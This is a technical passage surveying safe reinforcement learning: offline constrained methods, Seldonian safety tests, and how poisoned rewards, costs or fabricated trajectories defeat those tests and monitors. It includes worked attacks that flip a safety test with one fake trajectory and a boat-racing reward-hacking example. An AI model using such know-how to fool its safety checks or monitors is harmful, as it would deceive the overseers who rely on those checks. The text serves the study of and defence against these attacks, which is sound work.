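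If the requirement limits the share of bad episodes, Canary fits it better than a limit on average cost, provided that lower reward is acceptable. Costs must also occur often enough for Canary to estimate their spread. If even one violation is unacceptable, all of these methods need an additional safeguard, such as a shield that checks actions during deployment.

With any of these methods, the last policy of a training run may exceed the limit, because the cost may still be swinging when training ends. It is safer to save several policies during training, pick one, and measure its cost again on new episodes that were not used to choose it.

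## Certifying a policy from recorded data

The methods described so far measure a policy's cost by running it, which is dangerous when a bad policy can injure someone. *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives self-driving cars and factory robots as examples. Such machines often have long logs from human operators or older controllers, and offline safe reinforcement learning trains on those logs without running the policy.

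Each record in a log holds a state, an action, a reward, a cost and the next state. The learner has to find a policy within the cost limit using only these records. Someone then has to decide whether to believe the result, also without running the policy.

### What goes wrong when learning from a log

Most offline methods train two networks called critics. The cost critic Q_c(s, a) estimates the total future cost of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The reward critic Q_r does the same for reward. Training pushes the cost critic towards

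$$Q_c(s,a)=c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q_c(s',a')\big].$$

The next action a′ comes from the new policy, and the log may contain nothing like it. The critic still estimates its value, but the estimate may be badly wrong. Because training favours actions that look rewarding and safe, it tends to select those the critic overrates. If the policy could act, it would try such an action and the resulting data would reveal the error, but offline training collects no new data to correct it.

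One remedy is to keep the policy close to the log. BCQ-Lagrangian does this with batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which trains a network to imitate the logged actions and allows only small changes to them, and it adds a Lagrange multiplier on cost. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) point out in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that staying close to the log can conflict with the cost limit. If half the log comes from an unsafe controller, a policy that stays close to the log is partly unsafe too. Deleting the unsafe half removes many of the high-reward actions, some of which a safe policy could have used.

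### CPQ step by step

Xu and colleagues' own method, constraints penalized Q-learning (CPQ), treats unfamiliar actions as if they were unsafe. It has three steps.

1. Raise the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions. A separate network first learns which actions are typical of the log in each state. CPQ then samples actions from the current policy, flags the untypical ones, and trains the cost critic to minimise

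$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q_c-\text{target})^2\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big],$$

where the target is the right-hand side of the earlier equation, ν is the distribution of flagged actions and β is a weight. The second term pushes their estimated cost up. In practice β stops growing once that cost passes 1.5κ.

2. Cut unsafe actions out of the reward critic. Its target is r + γQ_r(s′, a′) if Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ κ, and just r otherwise. An action over the limit therefore contributes no future reward. This works as a penalty because Xu and colleagues assume rewards are never negative. With negative rewards, a future worth zero could look attractive.

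3. Train the policy to maximise Q_r, again counting only actions with Q_c ≤ κ.

Xu and colleagues prove that a large enough β lifts the estimated cost of flagged actions above κ. The proof assumes that each such action has nonzero probability in the log, so it covers rare actions but not absent ones. A second theorem shows that the policy's cost ends at or below κ, but only as estimated by the critic. It also bounds the loss of reward, with a factor of 4γ/(1 − γ)³, which is about four million at γ = 0.99.

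None of the three steps detects false cost records. For example, if movements through a camera's blind spot are common in the log, they look familiar and low-cost.

In their experiments, Xu and colleagues limited the torque that three simulated walking robots applied to their joints. Each dataset had two million records, half from a safe policy with low reward and half from an unsafe one with high reward. CPQ earned more reward than BCQ-Lagrangian while staying within the limit. Its torque was sometimes well below the limit because the method had flagged some ordinary actions as unfamiliar.

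### Constraining a pessimistic estimate

COptiDICE, the method of Lee and colleagues, weights the records instead of using the critics' estimates for single actions. Each weight is how often the new policy would visit a state and action, divided by how often the pair appears in the log. Suppose the delivery robot with two routes took the short one on half its logged trips. A new policy that takes it on 20% of trips gives those records a weight of 0.4 and the others 1.6. If the short route has a cost of 1 and the long route has none, the new policy's estimated cost per trip is 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.2.

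These estimates have sampling error, which Lee and colleagues observe matters more for cost than for reward. A reward estimate can be off by a constant and still rank actions correctly, whereas training compares the cost estimate directly with the limit. In their tests, constraining the plain cost estimate led to violations. COptiDICE therefore considers reweightings of the records that stay close to the original data, finds the one with the highest estimated cost, and keeps that estimate under κ.

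This protects against an unlucky sample, but not against records that all understate cost.

### How well offline methods keep the limit

Both methods did poorly in later tests. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) ran them on fifteen tasks from DSRL, a public collection of logged data for safe reinforcement learning. CPQ stayed within the cost budget on four tasks and COptiDICE on two. Copying the logged trajectories whose total cost was under budget, without any reinforcement learning, succeeded on twelve.

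Newer methods try to avoid estimating a policy's value offline, which is a fragile step. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) alternate between ordinary offline learning and an algorithm that adjusts the penalty on cost. They report that the method reliably met tight cost limits on the DSRL benchmark.

Logs from careful operators create a different problem because they contain few accidents. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose supervisor stops it just before each collision. The last recorded state is safe, so its cost is 0, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. A learner trained only on such records treats moving toward the obstacle as harmless.

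PROCO uses a language model to write a deliberately cautious cost function from a description of the hazard. A learned simulator then generates accidents that the recorded data lacks. When up to 100 real unsafe records are available, PROCO searches for a cost function that flags all of them. The method greatly reduced violations in simulated tasks, but the costs used to train the policy come from a language model's interpretation of the hazard.

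### Seldonian algorithms

None of these methods tells a user how likely the finished policy is to be unsafe. In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed a framework that puts this probability in the specification. The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behaviour, with g ≤ 0 meaning acceptable, and a permitted error rate δ. An algorithm a that turns data D into a policy a(D) is Seldonian if

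$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\;\ge\;1-\delta .$$

The name "Seldonian" comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The randomness is in the data, so with δ = 0.05, the algorithm should return an unacceptable policy for at most one dataset in twenty.

The algorithm splits the data in two. It uses the first part to choose one candidate policy, and the second to test whether that candidate is acceptable. If the test gives enough confidence, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the old policy stays in place.

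In an earlier version, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) used a fifth of the trajectories to search for a candidate policy and the rest to test it. The test data must stay out of the search because each candidate tested on it adds another chance of a false pass. With δ = 0.05, the upper bound on the error rate is 10% for two candidates and 100% for twenty.

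The 2019 experiments adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. A candidate dosing rule could replace the existing one only if it did not make low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm whose reward penalized low blood sugar often proposed rules that made it more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so over 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data.

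### Estimating a policy that nobody has run

The test has to score the candidate π_e using trajectories from the old policy π_b. Importance sampling does this by giving more weight to trajectories that the candidate would produce more often. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the world's transition probabilities. The transitions are the same for both policies, so they cancel in the ratio:

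$$w(H)=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat J(\pi_e)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(H_i)\,g(H_i).$$

In these formulas, g(H) is the return of trajectory H, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, where higher is better. The estimate is unbiased if π_b has a nonzero chance of taking every action that π_e might take. Computing it requires no model of the world, but it requires π_b's action probabilities, which a log of human driving does not include.

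A confidence bound then allows for bad luck in the sample. If the weighted returns are independent and lie between 0 and b, the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$J(\pi_e)\;\ge\;\hat J(\pi_e)-b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The candidate passes if the right-hand side is at least J(π_b), the old policy's expected return.

Here b is the largest possible weight, which can be enormous. Weighted importance sampling avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n. The estimate then stays between 0 and 1, so b = 1. However, the estimate is slightly biased, and the division makes the samples depend on each other, so the inequality no longer strictly applies. Practitioners still tend to prefer this method because it needs much less data.

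Thomas and colleagues also state that the 2015 guarantee assumes the world will behave as it did when the log was made. If the world changes, the guarantee is only approximate.

### A worked test

Suppose a delivery robot passes twelve crossings on every trip, and at each one it either waits or drives straight over. The old policy drives straight over 10% of the time and the candidate policy 20%. A trip scores 1 if nobody has to jump out of the robot's way and 0 otherwise. The old policy averages 0.80 and the candidate's true average is 0.70, so the test should reject the candidate.

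Each straight crossing multiplies a trip's weight by 0.2/0.1 = 2, and each wait by 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89. A trip with one straight crossing has a weight of 0.55, and a trip with five has a weight of 14. Twelve straight crossings in a row would give a weight of 2¹² = 4,096, but the old policy makes twelve in a row on only about one in a trillion trips.

The log has 1,500 trips. On average, the weights of all the trips sum to 1,500, and the weights of the trips that scored 1 sum to 1,050. If the sample matches these averages, both estimators give 1,050/1,500 = 0.70. With δ = 0.05, the square root in the bound is 0.0316, so the lower bound for weighted importance sampling is 0.70 − 0.0316 ≈ 0.67. This is below 0.80, so the candidate correctly fails.

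Now someone adds one fabricated trip with twelve straight crossings and a score of 1. The weighted estimate becomes

$$\frac{1{,}050+4{,}096}{1{,}500+4{,}096}=0.92,$$

and the lower bound rises to 0.89. The candidate passes, although 1,500 of the 1,501 records are genuine. The fabricated trip alone carries 73% of the total weight.

| Fabricated trips | Lower bound, weighted | Lower bound, plain |
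|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67, fails | −129, fails |
| 1 | 0.89, passes | −126, fails |
| 48 | 0.97, passes | 0.3, fails |
| 49 | 0.97, passes | 2.9, passes |

It takes more corrupted data to make plain importance sampling pass the bad candidate, because its margin of error is 4,096 × 0.0316 = 129. The same margin makes the method useless on uncorrupted data, since no candidate could pass, however safe. When it does pass the bad candidate, its lower bound is 2.9 on a score that cannot exceed 1, which an engineer could notice.

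### The attacker and the measure of security

The example follows the analysis in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, 2020). An attacker adds k fabricated trajectories to the data used for the safety test, to get approval for a candidate policy that is worse than the old one. The attacker knows both policies, the old policy's expected return, the estimator, the bound, δ and the whole dataset. An attacker could also block good candidates, but the paper does not analyze that case because it leaves the old policy running.

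Both lower bounds rise with a trajectory's weight and with its return. An attacker therefore does the most damage by adding k copies of whichever possible trajectory has the largest weight, each with a return of 1. A user who does not know how the environment behaves cannot easily tell these copies from a genuine rare event.

Their measure, α-security, is the amount α by which the user would have to raise the pass mark to cancel the attack. (It has nothing to do with the learning rate α used earlier.) A test is secure with constant α if, whatever k trajectories the attacker adds, an inferior candidate has less than a δ chance of reaching J(π_b) + α. Smaller values are better. For plain importance sampling with largest weight w_max, Ozisik and Thomas show that it is enough to take

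$$\alpha'=w_{\max}B,\qquad B=\frac{k}{n+k}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(n+k)}} .$$

In the robot example with k = 1, this gives 4,096 × 0.00068 = 2.8. No policy could honestly reach a pass mark of 3.6, because the highest possible score is 1. For weighted importance sampling, the corresponding value is about 1, which is equally unworkable.

Whether an attack flips the test depends on how far it can move the bound, which α′ measures, and on how close the bound was to the pass mark beforehand. In the example, the weighted estimator's bound starts 0.13 below the pass mark and the plain one's starts 130 below, so the weighted estimator's smaller α′ does not make it safer.

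### What happened in the grid world and the diabetes simulator

Ozisik and Thomas tested both estimators on two tasks. In the first, an agent crosses a 3 × 3 grid from one corner to the opposite corner. In the second, the policy sets two parameters of the calculator that decides insulin doses before meals for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved the simulator. Each dataset had 1,500 genuine trajectories, and the results are averages over 750 trials.

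| Task | Return, old policy | Return, candidate | Added to flip plain test | Added to flip weighted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.797 | 0.728 | 49 | 1 |
| Diabetes | 0.218 | 0.145 | 49 | 1 |

The change was abrupt. The inferior policy passed in about 0% of trials before these points and about 100% after them.

The figure is 49 in two unrelated tasks and in the robot example because the largest weight, when it is huge, multiplies both the attack and the margin of error, so it cancels. The attack then succeeds roughly when k exceeds √((n + k) ln(1/δ)/2), which depends only on the amount of data and δ. For n = 1,500 and δ = 0.05, the smallest such k is 49, or 3.2% of the enlarged dataset.

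Ozisik and Thomas compare 49 trajectories to a morning of data from a misconfigured insulin pump. An accident would usually do less harm per record than the attack, because it would rarely produce the trajectory with the largest weight. In the robot example, if a genuine trip with five straight crossings is wrongly scored as safe, the estimate moves by less than 0.01. A fault that affects every record is more worrying, because it can bias the estimate even when no weight is unusual.

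These attacks corrupt only the test, but others target the offline learner. Certified defences against poisoning limit how much a given number of altered records can change the policy it learns.

### Panacea and its price

Ozisik and Thomas's remedy, Panacea, caps every importance weight at a value c. The user specifies how many trajectories may be fabricated and what α is tolerable, and Panacea computes c from these. For plain importance sampling, c = α/B.

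The table shows how many fabricated trajectories it then took to flip the plain test's result. In each case, Panacea received the true number of fabricated trajectories, which a real user would have to guess.

| Tolerated α | Diabetes | Grid world |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 49 | 49 |
| 5 | 49 | 50 |
| 1 | 53 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 59 | 68 |
| 0.1 | never flipped | never flipped |

(Ozisik and Thomas's poster on the same work swaps 59 and 68.) The attack did not change the result of either test at α = 0.1, but looser settings helped little, even though returns cannot exceed 1 and an α of 0.5 is already very permissive.

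Capping the weights can also make good candidates fail. If the robot's owner allows for 49 fabricated trips and an α of 0.1, the cap is 3.1. Genuine trips with four or more straight crossings have weights above the cap, and they make up about a fifth of the trips the candidate would take. Even a flawless candidate, with a score of 1 on every trip, would then get a lower bound of about 0.78 from entirely genuine data and fail against a pass mark of 0.80.

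Panacea has a much larger drawback with weighted importance sampling. Its formula puts the cap below the smallest possible weight whenever α is one half or less. Every trajectory then has the same weight, so the estimate is the old policy's average recorded return, whichever candidate is being tested. This explains why the attack in the diabetes task needed 65 trajectories both at α = 0.01 and at α = 0.5. But with honest data, the test compares the old policy's average, minus a margin, with that same average, so almost no candidate can pass, however good it is.

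Capping weights is still sensible, particularly for the plain estimator, whose bound is otherwise too loose to use. Capping works best when the candidate is close to the old policy, because the largest genuine weights are then small and a low cap discards little. The largest possible weight is easy to compute before any test, and a very large one is a good reason to choose another candidate.

### Certifying the training data instead

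Haroon and Fleming certify the dataset but not the policy. Their method, certified safety curation, is for cases where nobody can write a trustworthy cost function but a person, whom they call the labeler, can still recognise unsafe behaviour.

The labeler first compares pairs of short clips and picks the safer one in each. A network learns from these comparisons to score states, and each trajectory's score is the average over its states. The labeler then judges whether each of 200 trajectories drawn at random from the log went over its cost budget. These judgments determine how much of the log is clean enough to use, and the policy learns by imitating that part.

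The procedure starts with the best-scoring 15% of trajectories and tests whether more than a quarter of them could be unsafe. About 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories should fall in this group. If a quarter of the group were unsafe, a sample of 30 would contain four or fewer unsafe trajectories slightly less than 10% of the time, so the group passes at the 10% level if the sample contains four or fewer. The procedure then tests larger groups until one fails, and keeps the last group that passed. If the first group fails, the procedure falls back on a cautious selection marked as uncertified.

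The certificate holds for a finite sample, whatever the distribution of the data. The procedure has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection that is more than a quarter unsafe. This does not guarantee that 90% of the certificates it issues are correct. On one task, which uses a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, the procedure issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of repeated draws, and all of those certificates were wrong.

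Policies trained this way stayed within budget on twelve of the fifteen DSRL tasks, but only four of the fifteen had a certificate, so the result is stronger evidence for filtering whole trajectories than for certification. The certified selections also helped a different learner, a sequence model. It exceeded the budget on both certified navigation tasks when trained on the full data, but stayed within budget in all 36 runs when trained on certified selections.

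A clean dataset can still produce an unsafe policy. On a simulated swimmer task, 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, well below the 25% target, yet the policy's average cost was 59 against a budget of 20. A policy that imitated only trajectories truly within the limit also exceeded the budget, with a cost of 37. Small copying errors can take a policy into states that are not in the log. To bound the policy's own cost, Haroon and Fleming had to run it and collect new episodes.

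The certificate also depends on the labeler's accuracy. Mistakes in the clip comparisons only worsen the ranking, which makes a certificate harder to get, but mistakes in the 200 budget judgements can make the certified bound false. In the experiments, the benchmark's cost function supplied those judgements, so they were always right. A person watching recordings might miss half of the unsafe trajectories. A selection certified as at most 25% unsafe could then be 50% unsafe, and no statistic computed from the same 200 labels would reveal it.

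## What the guarantees become when training signals are false

When training records are false, a policy's true cost can exceed the limit by an amount that depends on how large the errors are and where they occur.

### How errors add up

Suppose that no recorded cost differs from the true cost by more than η. A policy's discounted total is then wrong by at most η at the first step, γη at the second, γ²η at the third and so on:

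$$|J_c(\pi)-J_{\hat c}(\pi)|\;\le\;\eta+\gamma\eta+\gamma^2\eta+\dots=\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The monitor in the earlier example, which understates every cost by 0.01, reaches this bound, so nobody can tighten it without knowing more about the errors. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) proves the same for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the future return of each action. If an attacker can change each reward by at most Δ, the learned values end up within Δ/(1 − γ) of the correct ones, and an attacker who always subtracts the full Δ makes them too low by exactly that amount.

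False transitions can do more damage. Suppose that the simulator's transition probabilities are within a total variation distance ε of the real ones, which means that for any set of next states the two probabilities differ by at most ε. Picture the simulated robot arm and the real one moving together, and parting ways at each step with a probability of at most ε. After they part, their remaining costs can differ by at most c_max/(1 − γ), where c_max is the largest possible cost of one step. Adding up this risk over all steps, with discounting, gives

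$$\frac{\varepsilon\,c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\dots\big)=\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because a false cost affects one step, while a false transition can affect every step after it.

For example, suppose that the real arm has a 0.1% chance at each step of jamming inside the zone reserved for people, where every step costs 1. The simulator leaves this out, so it correctly records a cost of 0 for everything that happens in it. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 9.9 and the arm's true cost is about 9.0. (The bound is higher because it counts the risk of jamming again after the arm has already jammed.)

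If costs and transitions are both wrong, the two bounds add. A designer who knew η and ε could subtract the sum from the limit before training. With γ = 0.99, c_max = 1, η = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, a discounted limit of 25 would shrink to 25 − 10 − 9.9 = 5.1. For CPO, this margin is in addition to the error term in its own bound.

### Where errors do the most damage

These bounds assume the worst at every step. The actual error for a given policy is an average over the states and actions that the policy uses:

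$$J_c(\pi)-J_{\hat c}(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi}\big[c(s,a)-\hat c(s,a)\big].$$

As before, d^π is the discounted distribution of states that the policy visits. Errors in states the policy never visits don't affect this difference, so an attacker who can make only a limited number of changes gains most by making them in states the policy will visit.

Suppose an attacker can erase the cost from 1% of the records in a log. If the attacker picks the records at random, a policy's recorded cost is about 1% too low. But if that 1% covers every record from one passage through the forbidden zone, a policy that stays in the passage has a recorded cost of 0. Its true cost is 1 per step, or 100 in total with γ = 0.99. As with the camera's blind spot, training will favour the passage if it is quicker.

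### The delivery robot with false cost records

The delivery robot example illustrates how false costs affect a constrained learner. When the recorded costs are accurate, the robot takes the short route (reward 10, cost 1) on 20% of trips and the long route (reward 6, cost 0) on the rest, so its average cost per trip equals its limit of 0.2.

Now suppose that a faulty monitor records a cost of 0 on a random fraction f of short trips. The average recorded cost of a short trip falls to 1 − f, so a policy that takes the short route with probability p has a recorded cost of p(1 − f). Training raises p until this reaches 0.2 or p reaches 1:

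$$p=\min\Big(1,\;\frac{0.2}{1-f}\Big).$$

Every short trip truly costs 1, so p is also the true cost per trip.

| Short-trip costs recorded as 0 (f) | Recorded cost | True cost (limit 0.2) | Multiple of limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 6.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 1.1 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

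As before, when the monitor misses half the costs, the true cost doubles. When it misses 80%, the robot takes the short route every time, and the true cost is five times the limit. The recorded cost never exceeds 0.2, and the reward rises as the monitor gets worse, so an engineer who saw only the recorded cost and the reward would think training had gone better.

### Two worlds with the same records

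A better learning algorithm would not solve this. Compare two worlds:

- In the honest world, the short route endangers someone on 20% of trips. The monitor records a cost of 1 on those trips and 0 on the rest. Taking the short route every time has a true cost of 0.2, so it meets the limit and is the best policy.
- In the falsified world, the short route endangers someone on every trip, but the monitor misses a random 80% of the costs. Taking the short route every time has a true cost of 1.

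In both worlds, each short trip produces a recorded cost of 1 with probability 0.2, independently of other trips, and long trips always produce 0. The rewards are also the same in both worlds. The records therefore have the same probability distribution, so any algorithm that is given only the records will choose its policy in the same way in both worlds, however much data it has.

If the algorithm chooses a probability p, it gives up 4(1 − p) in reward per trip in the honest world and exceeds the limit by p − 0.2 in the falsified one. No value of p avoids both problems, because avoiding the loss requires p = 1 and avoiding the violation requires p ≤ 0.2. For example, p = 0.6 loses 1.6 in reward per trip in the honest world and incurs three times the permitted cost in the falsified one.

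A designer can cautiously assume that the monitor misses 80% of costs. The robot will then be safe in both worlds, but it will earn 6.8 instead of 10 in the honest one. The designer cannot tell from the records whether this caution is necessary, so someone has to check the monitor independently. In this example, one reliable check of a short trip with a recorded cost of 0 would be enough, because such trips are harmless in the honest world and dangerous in the falsified one.

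In *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Huang and Zhu report that Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues found that false rewards can make a learner perform worse, and can have disastrous consequences if the learner is highly intelligent (*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, 2017). One reason to expect this is that a stronger learner searches more thoroughly, so it is more likely to find situations in which its reward is wrong. This can happen without an attacker. Huang and Zhu cite a boat-racing game in which a learner earned a high score by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race.

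### False rewards with honest costs

If the cost signals are correct and training enforces the limit exactly, false rewards cannot make the trained policy violate it, because whether a policy satisfies J_c(π) ≤ κ does not depend on rewards. False rewards can still change which of the permitted policies training selects.

A policy trained on false rewards may be worse even if it stays within its cost limit. False rewards can lead it to use the whole limit when accurate rewards would have kept its cost well below that. They can also favour a policy with rare but long violations, which a limit on average cost allows.

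A Lagrangian method enforces the limit by penalizing cost with a multiplier λ, so the result also depends on whether λ can rise far enough. Suppose an attacker changes the recorded reward of the short route from 10 to 100. The two routes are then equally attractive when 100 − λ = 6, so λ has to reach 94 instead of 4. If the software caps λ at 50, the short route is still worth 50 after the penalty, compared with 6 for the long route. The robot takes the short route every time and incurs five times the allowed cost, even though every recorded cost is correct.

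Without a cap, λ eventually reaches 94. With the learning rate of 0.1 used earlier, it rises by 0.08 per update, so this takes 1,175 updates instead of 50. Until then, the robot takes the short route on every trip.

Limiting the rewards makes it safe to cap the multiplier λ. Suppose the designer clips every recorded reward to between 0 and 10. No policy can then appear to earn more than 10 per trip, and the long route leaves 0.2 of the cost allowance unused. The bound given earlier then shows that a λ above 10/0.2 = 50 is never necessary, whatever rewards an attacker reports.

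### Steering a learner that has no cost limit

Most of the theory on false training signals concerns ordinary learners, which maximise one reward or minimise one cost and have no separate limit. In this work, the attacker usually wants the learner to adopt a target policy.

One measure of an attack's difficulty is how much the attacker must change each signal. Huang and Zhu consider a learner that minimises a single cost, and an attacker who always falsifies the cost of a given state and action in the same way. They prove that Q-learning still converges, and that the error in its values is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the size of the falsification. If D is the distance from the correct values to the nearest ones that would make the attacker's target policy optimal, a falsification smaller than (1 − γ)D cannot make the learner adopt that policy.

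They also give an exact condition for success. Let J̃(s) be the target policy's total cost from state s under the falsified costs c̃. The learner adopts the target policy if and only if, for every state s and every other action a,

$$\tilde c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde J(s')\;>\;\tilde J(s).$$

In words, departing from the target policy for one step has to look more expensive than following it.

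Huang and Zhu show that, for some problems, an attacker who controls the costs in only a few states can impose the target policy, whatever the true costs are. Whether this is possible depends on the target policy, the transitions and the discount factor.

Errors can also spread from one state to others when a learner estimates their values with a shared network or formula. Huang and Zhu simulated a random walk over 20 states and changed the cost of the last state from 1 to 20. The learner fitted one curve with only three parameters to all 20 values, so the change distorted its estimates for other states too.

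Zhang and colleagues find similar thresholds for Q-learning when the attacker can change each reward by at most Δ. If the best action in every state beats the next best by at least g, the learner eventually finds the correct policy whenever Δ < (1 − γ)g/2. If the attacker's target action is never worse than the alternatives by more than g, the attack can succeed whenever Δ > (1 + γ)g/2. For a single decision (γ = 0) with a gap of 4, as in the robot's choice without a cost limit, both thresholds are 2. With the same gap and γ = 0.99, the thresholds are 0.02 and 3.98, and an attack with Δ between them may or may not succeed.

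Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should make good actions much more rewarding than bad ones, but this advice does not carry over to a constrained learner. At the correct multiplier, λ = 4, the robot's two routes have equal value, so the gap and the safe threshold are both 0. Both are also 0 whenever the best policy within a limit has to randomise. This is consistent with the table of false cost records, where missing 10% of the costs raised the true cost by 11%.

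#### How cheap an attack can be

An attack on a learner that keeps collecting data can require less tampering over time. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) studies learners that maximise average reward per step. The attacker changes the signal only when the learner departs from the attacker's target policy. As the learner comes to prefer that policy, it departs less often, so the average change per step shrinks towards zero.

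In simulations where the attacker falsified a complete model once, before the learner planned with it, attacks that also altered the target policy's rewards needed smaller changes than attacks that left those rewards alone. Against a learner that kept collecting data, the total change these attacks required grew in proportion to time, because the attacker had to keep making changes after the learner had adopted the target policy.

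Rakhsha and colleagues show that an attacker who can change rewards without limit can make any target policy optimal. Changing only the transitions may not be enough, because if every action earns the same reward in every state, it makes no difference where the actions lead. In a test with four states, attacks on the transitions became impossible once the target policy had to beat the alternatives by more than 0.85, while attacks on the rewards always worked.

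Hiding unsafe behaviour from a cost limit takes more tampering than this kind of steering. To keep the robot on the short route, an attacker must keep erasing the costs recorded there, so the number of erased costs grows in proportion to the number of trips. A fixed dataset lacks this protection because the attacker has to falsify it only once.

*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows that what an attacker must control depends on whether recorded rewards are bounded. If they have to stay between 0 and 1, no attack on rewards alone can impose the attacker's target policy in some problems, and no attack on actions alone can in others. Both results assume that the attacker changes nothing while the learner follows the target policy. An attacker who can change both rewards and actions always succeeds. The total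 change grows only as √T over T episodes, apart from logarithmic factors, so training four times as long roughly doubles it. If recorded rewards can take any value, changing rewards alone is enough, and the total change is again of order √T.

This is another reason to reject rewards outside the expected range. It is also a reason to record what the motors did separately from what the policy commanded, so that an attacker who replaces actions has to falsify both records.

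#### Which problems resist attack

Some problems resist cheap attacks even when the learner has no defence. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, give an exact test for linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of a fixed set of features. The test searches for a false reward function that meets three conditions:

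- In every state that the target policy visits, the target action beats all others by at least some margin.
- The target policy's own rewards stay the same, so the attacker pays nothing once the learner follows it.
- The parameters of the false reward function stay within a size limit.

If the largest achievable margin is positive, an attack can succeed against any learner whose average regret shrinks to zero, with total tampering that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If the margin is zero or negative, at least one standard learner cannot be controlled with so little tampering. The difference arises because features link actions together. If a target action and a better alternative have similar features, the attacker cannot make the alternative look worse without also changing the target action's reward.

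Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three simulated control tasks, using linear features that a neural network had learned. For each task they collected 100 versions that the test classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust. The attacker achieved the intended behaviour in 97% to 100% of the vulnerable versions and in 7% to 12% of the robust ones. The features differ between training runs, and the same task can be vulnerable in one run and robust in another.

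None of these five papers analyses a learner with a separate cost limit. Their bounds on how far false signals can move a policy's estimated value still apply to J_c, because it is an ordinary total of discounted costs. Their results on imposing a target policy apply to a Lagrangian learner only while λ stays fixed, because once λ changes in response to recorded costs, the learner maximises a different objective from the one the attacker planned for.

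### Learning under a limit with a corruption budget

For constrained learners, the main positive results bound the damage in terms of a corruption budget C, the total amount of change in the training signals. They use two measures of performance over T episodes. Regret is how much less reward the learner earned than the best fixed policy that meets the cost limit on average over those episodes. Violation is the total amount by which the current policy's expected cost exceeded the limit in each episode, counting episodes below the limit as zero.

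Ideally, both would grow more slowly than T, so that their averages per episode shrink to zero. Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009 that no algorithm can guarantee this when an adversary may choose new costs in every episode (reported in Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024, *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints*).

The delivery robot illustrates the conflict. Suppose the short route has a cost of 0.4 on each trip in the first half and 0 in the second half. Its average cost is 0.2, which equals the limit, so the best fixed policy takes it every time. To earn almost as much reward, a learner must take the short route on almost every trip in the first half too. Each of those trips exceeds the limit by 0.2, so the total violation is about 0.1T.

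Stradi and colleagues avoid the impossibility by letting the guarantee weaken as the signals change more. With a single cost limit, they define the corruption of the costs as

$$C_{\text{cost}}=\min_{g}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|\mathbb{E}[g_t]-g\big\|_1 ,$$

where g_t lists the costs of all state–action pairs in episode t, and g is a single fixed list chosen to be as close to them as possible. They define the corruption of the rewards in the same way, and C is the larger of the two. Their algorithm's regret and violation are both of order √T + C, apart from logarithmic factors. If C is much smaller than T, the average violation per episode becomes small. If C is proportional to T, the bound promises nothing, as Mannor's result requires.

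#### Widening the confidence bounds

The algorithm estimates the cost of each state–action pair by averaging its recorded costs, then allows for an error of

$$\xi=\min\left\{1,\;\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2mT|X||A|/\delta)}{2N}}+\frac{C}{N}+\frac{C}{T}\right\}.$$

Here N is the number of visits to the pair, m the number of cost limits, |X| and |A| the numbers of states and actions, and δ the permitted probability of error. The square root accounts for ordinary sampling error. C/N accounts for the possibility that all the corruption fell on this pair's N records, and C/T for the difference between the fixed list g and the average of the costs over all episodes.

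The wider range that comes with a larger C allows riskier behaviour early in training, because the algorithm is optimistic. It uses the lowest possible value for each cost and the highest for each reward, so that it never rules out the best policy by mistake.

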